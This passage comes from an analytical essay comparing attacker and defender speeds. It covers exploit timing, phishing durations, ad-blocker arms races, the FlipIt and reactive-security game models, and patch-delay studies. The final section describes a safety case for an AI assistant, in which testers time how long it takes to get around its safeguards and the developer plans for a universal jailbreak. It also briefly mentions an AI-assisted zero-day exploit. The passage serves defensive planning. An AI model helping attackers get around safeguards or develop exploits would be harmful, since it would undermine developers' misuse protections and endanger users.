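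VulnCheck concludes that the available evidence doesn't support the hype. The low exploitation rate is weak support for that view, because defenders found many of these flaws in order to fix them first, and there would be few attacks if they succeeded. Attackers also had little time to exploit flaws published in May or June before the period ended. With only 14 cases, the true rate could be from about 0.7% to 2.2%. The gap between 23,019 findings and 126 entries does suggest that checking, reporting and repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them.

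Observed attacks are scarcer. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described the first zero-day exploit that the company believes an attacker developed with AI. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google thinks it may have prevented that. This one case shows that attackers can develop exploits with AI, but not how much time AI saved them.

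The fall in Mandiant's mean is poor evidence of an AI effect. Most of the fall happened by 2023, and Kutscher writes that Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. Charrier and colleagues forecast that AI would speed up both attackers and defenders in 2026.

If AI helped attackers to turn announcements into exploits, more flaws should fall into the 1–31 day group in the table above. That group did grow, with 75 flaws in the first half of 2026 compared with 80 in all of 2025. This is the most suggestive figure in VulnCheck's data, though the company doesn't remark on it. The growth may have other causes, since a third of the newly exploited flaws were in website software, mostly WordPress plugins, which is an unusually high share. VulnCheck also counts about 200 flaws exploited within a month of publication, much as in earlier periods, while the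 number of new CVE entries rose by 45% in half a year. All these figures stop in June 2026, so they don't show the effect of the stronger models released since.

### Phishing campaigns last hours

Phishing campaigns are too short to measure usefully in days. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) timed them using the server logs of the companies being impersonated. Many fake login pages load logos and other files from the real company's servers, so each visit appears in that company's logs. Over one year, the researchers recorded 4.8 million victims visiting such pages.

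The average phishing campaign lasted 21 hours from its start to its last victim. Anti-phishing services detected it about nine hours after the first victim arrived, and browser warnings took another seven hours to reach full coverage, about 16 hours after that first victim. At least 7.4% of visitors gave away their passwords and later suffered a fraudulent transaction.

A small group of campaigns accounted for 89% of the victims, so most victims did not encounter a typical campaign. Detecting those few campaigns an hour sooner would protect far more people than detecting all the others an hour sooner. The method misses phishing pages that use a copy of the company's logo instead of loading it from the company's servers.

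Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *7 Days Later*, checked 286,237 phishing addresses every half hour. The sites stayed up for a mean of 54 hours but a median of 5.5. The newer study measured how long a site stayed online, which can be long after its last victim, so it doesn't show whether phishing has sped up or slowed down since 2020.

A new campaign is also not necessarily a new generation. A scammer who moves the same fake page to a new address every day has a campaign time of one day, but may not have changed methods for a year. Bigger changes are slower. SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that email phishing was the way in for 22% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2022 and 6% in 2025. Kutscher attributes the decline to better automated defences and says that attackers have turned to phone calls. These calls, which involve no web page for a browser to block, accounted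 for 11%.

Some very short times reflect planning rather than quick reactions. In 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, one group broke in and passed its access to another. The median time before this hand-off fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's malware during the break-in, which removes the delay.

### Dating moves from ad-blocking lists

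Ad blocking is a milder contest with unusually good records. Browser extensions hide advertisements, some websites detect the extensions and block access to their pages, and volunteers write filter rules that disable the detectors. The volunteers keep these rules in public lists with a full, dated history of changes.

The websites' moves are harder to date. Iqbal, Shafiq and Qian (2017), in *The Ad Wars*, looked for them by applying two popular rule lists to five years of Internet Archive copies of the 5,000 most visited sites. The lists' coverage had improved considerably since 2014, and by the end of the five years they matched detectors on about 9% of the sites.

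With both histories, one can measure the delay between a detector's first appearance on a site and the first rule that disables it. The result is only as precise as the archive. If the archive saved a page without the detector in March and with it in May, the start date could be wrong by two months. The lists also depend on user complaints, so the delay includes the time it took someone to notice and report the problem.

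More seriously, researchers who use the rules to find detectors will miss any detector that no rule matches. The record then leaves out the volunteers' worst failures, which makes the volunteers look faster than they are. Iqbal and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise detectors from their code, which can help find the missing ones.

### Measured speeds

| What happened | Time | Clock starts | Clock ends | Data from |
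|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers exploit a flaw (mean) | −7 days, estimated | Patch released | First known exploitation | 2025 |
| Attackers exploit a flaw (median) | 80 days | CVE entry published | First evidence of exploitation | First half of 2026 |
| CISA lists a severe flaw as exploited (median) | 5 days | Flaw published | Flaw added to CISA's catalogue | 2025 |
| An organisation patches a flaw fully (median) | 43 days | Flaw detected | Patching complete | 2024–2025 |
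| An organisation patches one machine (median) | 9 days | Flaw detected on the machine | Flaw closed on the machine | 2025 |
| Intruders hand access to another group (median) | 22 seconds | First access | Hand-off | 2025 |
| A phishing campaign runs its course (mean) | 21 hours | Campaign starts | Last victim visits | Published 2020 |
| Defenders detect a phishing campaign (mean) | 9 hours | First victim visits | First detection | Published 2020 |

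## What being slower costs

A company that takes 43 days to patch its systems may lose a great deal or nothing, depending on what attackers do in that time and whether the company notices. Two well-known models have nearly opposite results. In the game FlipIt, the slower side lacks control most of the time. In a 2009 model of reactive security, a defender who only responds to past attacks does almost as well as one with the best possible plan.

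### Holding something that others can take

*FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) describes a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for one resource, such as an online account. Either side can take it at any time by paying for a move. The attacker might steal the password, and the defender might reset it. Neither side sees the other's moves, and a player learns who held the resource only by moving. Each side wants to hold the resource for as long as possible without spending too much on moves.

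In the simplest version, both sides move at fixed intervals from random starting points. Suppose the defender resets the password every 30 days and the attacker steals it every 7. After each reset, the defender keeps the account until the next theft. The reset is equally likely to fall anywhere in the attacker's seven-day cycle, so this takes 3.5 days on average. The defender therefore holds the account for 3.5 days in every 30:

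$$\frac{7/2}{30} = \frac{7}{60} \approx 11.7\%.$$

In general, if the slower side makes $\alpha_s$ moves a day and the faster side makes $\alpha_f$, the slower side's share of the time is

$$\frac{\alpha_s}{2\alpha_f},$$

and the faster side has the rest. This matches the formula in the paper, which then subtracts the cost of the moves. Against an attacker who moves every seven days, the defender would get the following results if each reset cost as much as one day of control is worth:

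| Defender moves every | Share of time in control | Share minus cost of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 12% | 8% |
| 14 days | 25% | 18% |
| 7 days | 50% | 36% |
| 3.5 days | 75% | 46% |
| 1 day | 93% | −7% |

While the defender is slower than the attacker, each extra reset adds 3.5 days of control. Once the defender is faster, a growing share of resets happen when the defender already has the account, so each extra reset adds less. If a reset costs less than 3.5 days of control, the defender therefore does best to reset at least as often as the attacker. If it costs more, the defender does best not to reset at all. Being somewhat slower is hardly ever the best choice, at least while the attacker's pace stays the same.

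A regular schedule is also risky because an attacker who learns it can steal the new password immediately after each reset. The 30-day defender's share would then fall from 12% to almost nothing, and so would the 3.5-day defender's 75%, provided 3.5 days of control is worth more to the attacker than the effort of a theft. Van Dijk and colleagues show that a defender can prevent this by resetting at random moments, so that the time since the last reset doesn't help predict the next one. By their formula, random resets that average one every 30 days give the defender 10.8% of the time, only slightly less than the 11.7% from regular resets.

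### What the game leaves out

The measured times for patching and exploitation shouldn't be used in this formula, because a move in FlipIt takes the resource back completely, whereas a patch closes a hole without removing an intruder already inside. Van Dijk and colleagues note that reinstalling a machine's software will recover it from an attacker who used a zero-day, but patching it won't. Generation time is also a poor substitute for the interval between moves if many new generations achieve nothing.

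The game also treats harm as proportional to time. This is reasonable for a hijacked server that sends spam, but not for a customer database, which an attacker can copy in an hour. The paper lists further omissions, including moves that fail, limited budgets and costs that change over time.

Another simplification is that the original game has only one resource. *FlipThem* (Laszka, Horvath and colleagues, 2014) extends it to several, which can make a large difference. A defender who controls each of ten machines 75% of the time, independently of the others, controls all ten at once only 5.6% of the time. Researchers still build on the original game. *BG-FlipIn* (2025) starts from the fixed-interval version, and *PoolFlip* (2025) trains players against a pool of different strategies.

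### Faster, stronger or dearer

A defender can update more often, make each update more effective, or make attacks more expensive. FlipIt can compare these options, but the result depends on whether the attacker responds to the change.

If the defender moves every $d$ days and an attack costs as much as $k$ days of control, the attacker's best interval is $\sqrt{2kd}$, as long as $d$ is more than $2k$. An attacker who moves every seven days against a 30-day defender is therefore behaving optimally if an attack costs about 0.82 days of control. Starting from there, three changes would have these effects on the defender's share:

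| Change | Attacker keeps moving every 7 days | Attacker switches to the best interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 12% |
| Defender moves every 15 days | 23% | 17% |
| Half of all attacks fail at random | 33% | 20% |
| Each attack costs twice as much | 12% | 17% |

Doubling the defender's speed at first doubles the share of time the defender is in control, but the attacker then speeds up to about one attack every five days, which erases more than half of the gain. Doubling the cost of an attack does nothing until the attacker responds, and then helps as much as doubling the defender's speed, so the defender should buy whichever is cheaper. Making half of all attacks fail helps more than either, partly because a failed attack leaves the defender in control for another full cycle.

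Larger changes can end the contest. If $d$ is less than $2k$, the attacker loses money on every attack and does best to stop. In the example, the defender could reach that point by moving about 18 times as often, by making attacks about 18 times as expensive, or by combining the two, such as moving six times as often and roughly tripling the cost of an attack. An attacker who knows the defender's fixed schedule would stop only if $d$ were less than $k$, which would require a change twice as large.

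To choose between these options, a defender needs to measure the attacker's pace before and after a change. If attacks speed up whenever updates do, the money may be better spent on making attacks harder. The gap between generation time and effective generation time also matters, because if only one update in three helps, as seemed to be the case for Snort on the honeypot traffic, making every update effective could achieve as much as releasing three times as many.

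### When reacting is enough

*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) analyses how much a defender loses by waiting to be attacked. In its model, an attack follows a path of links through a system, for example from the internet to a web server and on to a database. The defender divides a fixed budget $B$ among the links, and money spent on a link makes it more expensive for the attacker to use. The attacker sees this allocation and chooses a path. The defender then sees the path and shifts money towards its links before the next attack, without knowing what the attacker wants or which other links exist.

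They compare this defender with one who knows the whole system in advance and chooses the best fixed allocation of the same budget. Over $T$ attacks on a system with $N$ links, the attacker's average extra profit against the reactive defender is at most

$$B\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2T}} + \frac{B(\ln N + \overline{w^{-1}})}{T}.$$

Here $w$ is how hard a link is to defend, and $\overline{w^{-1}}$ is the average of $1/w$ over all links. The limit shrinks towards zero as attacks accumulate. It grows slowly with the size of the system, because $N$ appears only inside a logarithm.

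The theorem assumes that the defender responds before the next attack, but a simple argument extends it to slower defenders. A defender whose response takes effect ten attacks later can treat the attacks as ten interleaved contests, each with a tenth as many attacks to learn from. With ten links and $w = 1$ for each, the limits on extra profit per attack, as a share of the budget, are:

| Attacks | Response before the next attack | Response ten attacks later |
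|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 3.7% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 1.1% | 3.7% |

The important measure is how many chances the defender has had to respond. A defender who responds daily gets 100 chances in just over three months, while one who responds monthly needs more than eight years.

These worst-case limits can be too loose to be useful. If attackers use one link per attack and spread their attacks evenly over all ten links, even the best fixed plan makes each attack cost only 10% of $B$. A possible shortfall of 14% of $B$ is more than that, so the limit guarantees nothing. A shortfall of 1.1% of $B$ is still about a ninth of what the best plan achieves.

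In practice, the reactive defender may well do better than a planner, since no planner knows everything. If a company has ten databases and attackers want only one, a planner who doesn't know which one spreads the budget evenly, leaving the valuable database a tenth as hard to attack as it could be. The reactive defender learns which database attackers want by seeing what they attack. Reacting also avoids spending money on attacks that never come, and attackers exploit only about 1.4% of published flaws.

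But reacting too strongly is a mistake. If attackers alternate between two links and the defender always moves the whole budget to the link attacked last, no attack meets any resistance. A fixed, even split would do much better. Barth and colleagues therefore recommend taking all past attacks into account, with less weight on older ones.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- no single attack is catastrophic
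- the defender can move money between links without losing any
- the defender sees every attack
- an attacker's costs rise in proportion to spending on defence.

A company that has signed a five-year contract for one security product doesn't meet the second condition, and a company that discovers intrusions months later doesn't meet the third. FlipIt gives a much more pessimistic answer, largely because its defender never sees the attacks and loses control until it moves again.

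The theorem also measures the attacker's profit instead of the defender's losses. In the model, the defender's spending makes an attack more expensive but never stops it, so the attacker takes the same things under either defence. Both defences also face the same sequence of attacks, although a good fixed plan might have led some attackers to go elsewhere.

### What delay cost in real campaigns

Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci (*Software Updates Strategies*, 2022) used records of real attacks to estimate the harm from delaying updates. They collected about 350 campaigns by 86 skilled and persistent groups between 2008 and 2020, then worked out how companies with different update policies would have fared. The study covered five Windows programs, including Office and Acrobat Reader.

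Compared with a company that installed every update immediately, one that waited a month had 4.9 times the odds of being compromised, and one that waited three months had 9.1 times the odds. The probability of being compromised rises less steeply than the odds. If the immediate updater had a 14% chance of being compromised, the other two would have chances of about 44% and 60%. Most of that increase comes from the first month of delay, so a company that cuts its delay from three months to one removes less than half of the added risk.

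Even a company that updated immediately would have been compromised in 14% to 33% of cases if attacked. Di Tizio and colleagues also found that a company could install only the versions that fix publicly known flaws, about 12% of all updates, without significantly changing its odds of being compromised compared with installing every version. It could then use the time it saved to test those updates faster. The records come from public reports and end in 2020, before much of the recent fall in the time to exploit, so a month's delay may well be riskier now.

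### When there is no second chance

Reacting fails against a catastrophic attack because there is no later round in which to use the lesson. One alternative is to remove the target, for instance by withdrawing a powerful password or deleting a destructive tool. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, compare the cost of this with the cost of detection that has to keep pace with an improving attacker. If the attacker's capability grows at a yearly rate $g$, detection costs $C$ a year at the start, and $r$ is the discount rate (how much less a cost counts for each year it lies in the future), the total cost of detection in today's money is

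$$\frac{C}{r-g}.$$

With their illustrative values of $r = 10\%$ and $C = 0.5$, detection costs 5 if the attacker doesn't improve, 10 if $g$ is 5%, and 50 if $g$ is 9%. Removing the target costs 2 in every case.

This is a good argument for removing targets that nobody needs, but a weaker one for cutting spending on detection. Nagaraj and Lee themselves point out that detection limits damage a company can undo, while removal prevents damage it can't. The formula also assumes that detection never gets cheaper. If its unit cost fell at a rate $h$, the total would be $C/(r+h-g)$, and a defender who improved as fast as the attacker ($h = g$) would pay 5 regardless of $g$.

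Often a company can only make a target harder to attack, and stronger attackers may then find new targets. In the model, the cost advantage of hardening over detection grows without limit only if attackers don't find new targets. Hardening also leads attackers to invest less, because they expect to gain less. If hardening halves the harm that a given level of capability can do, attackers also halve their investment, and total harm falls to a quarter of what it was.

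A developer that can't remove a dangerous capability can set itself a deadline for repairs. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work for an AI assistant. Testers record how long they need to get around the safeguards. The developer adds that time to the effort that causing harm already takes, and compares the total with experts' estimates of how long would-be attackers are willing to spend. This gives an estimate of risk, which the developer keeps updating after release and must act on before it passes a set limit. The example allows one month for a repair, a figure Clymer and colleagues call an arbitrary stand-in.

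The slower a developer is to make repairs, the wider the margin it needs. If the estimated risk doubles every month, a developer that takes a week to make repairs can wait until the risk reaches about 85% of the limit. One that takes a month has to start at half the limit, and one that takes three months has to start at an eighth.

Risk may also jump overnight, for example if someone publishes a universal jailbreak. So Clymer and colleagues also require the risk to stay below the limit for the whole repair period even if the safeguards suddenly stop working. If an unprotected model would pass the limit within two weeks, the developer must be able to repair the safeguards in less than two weeks, however long they would take to break.
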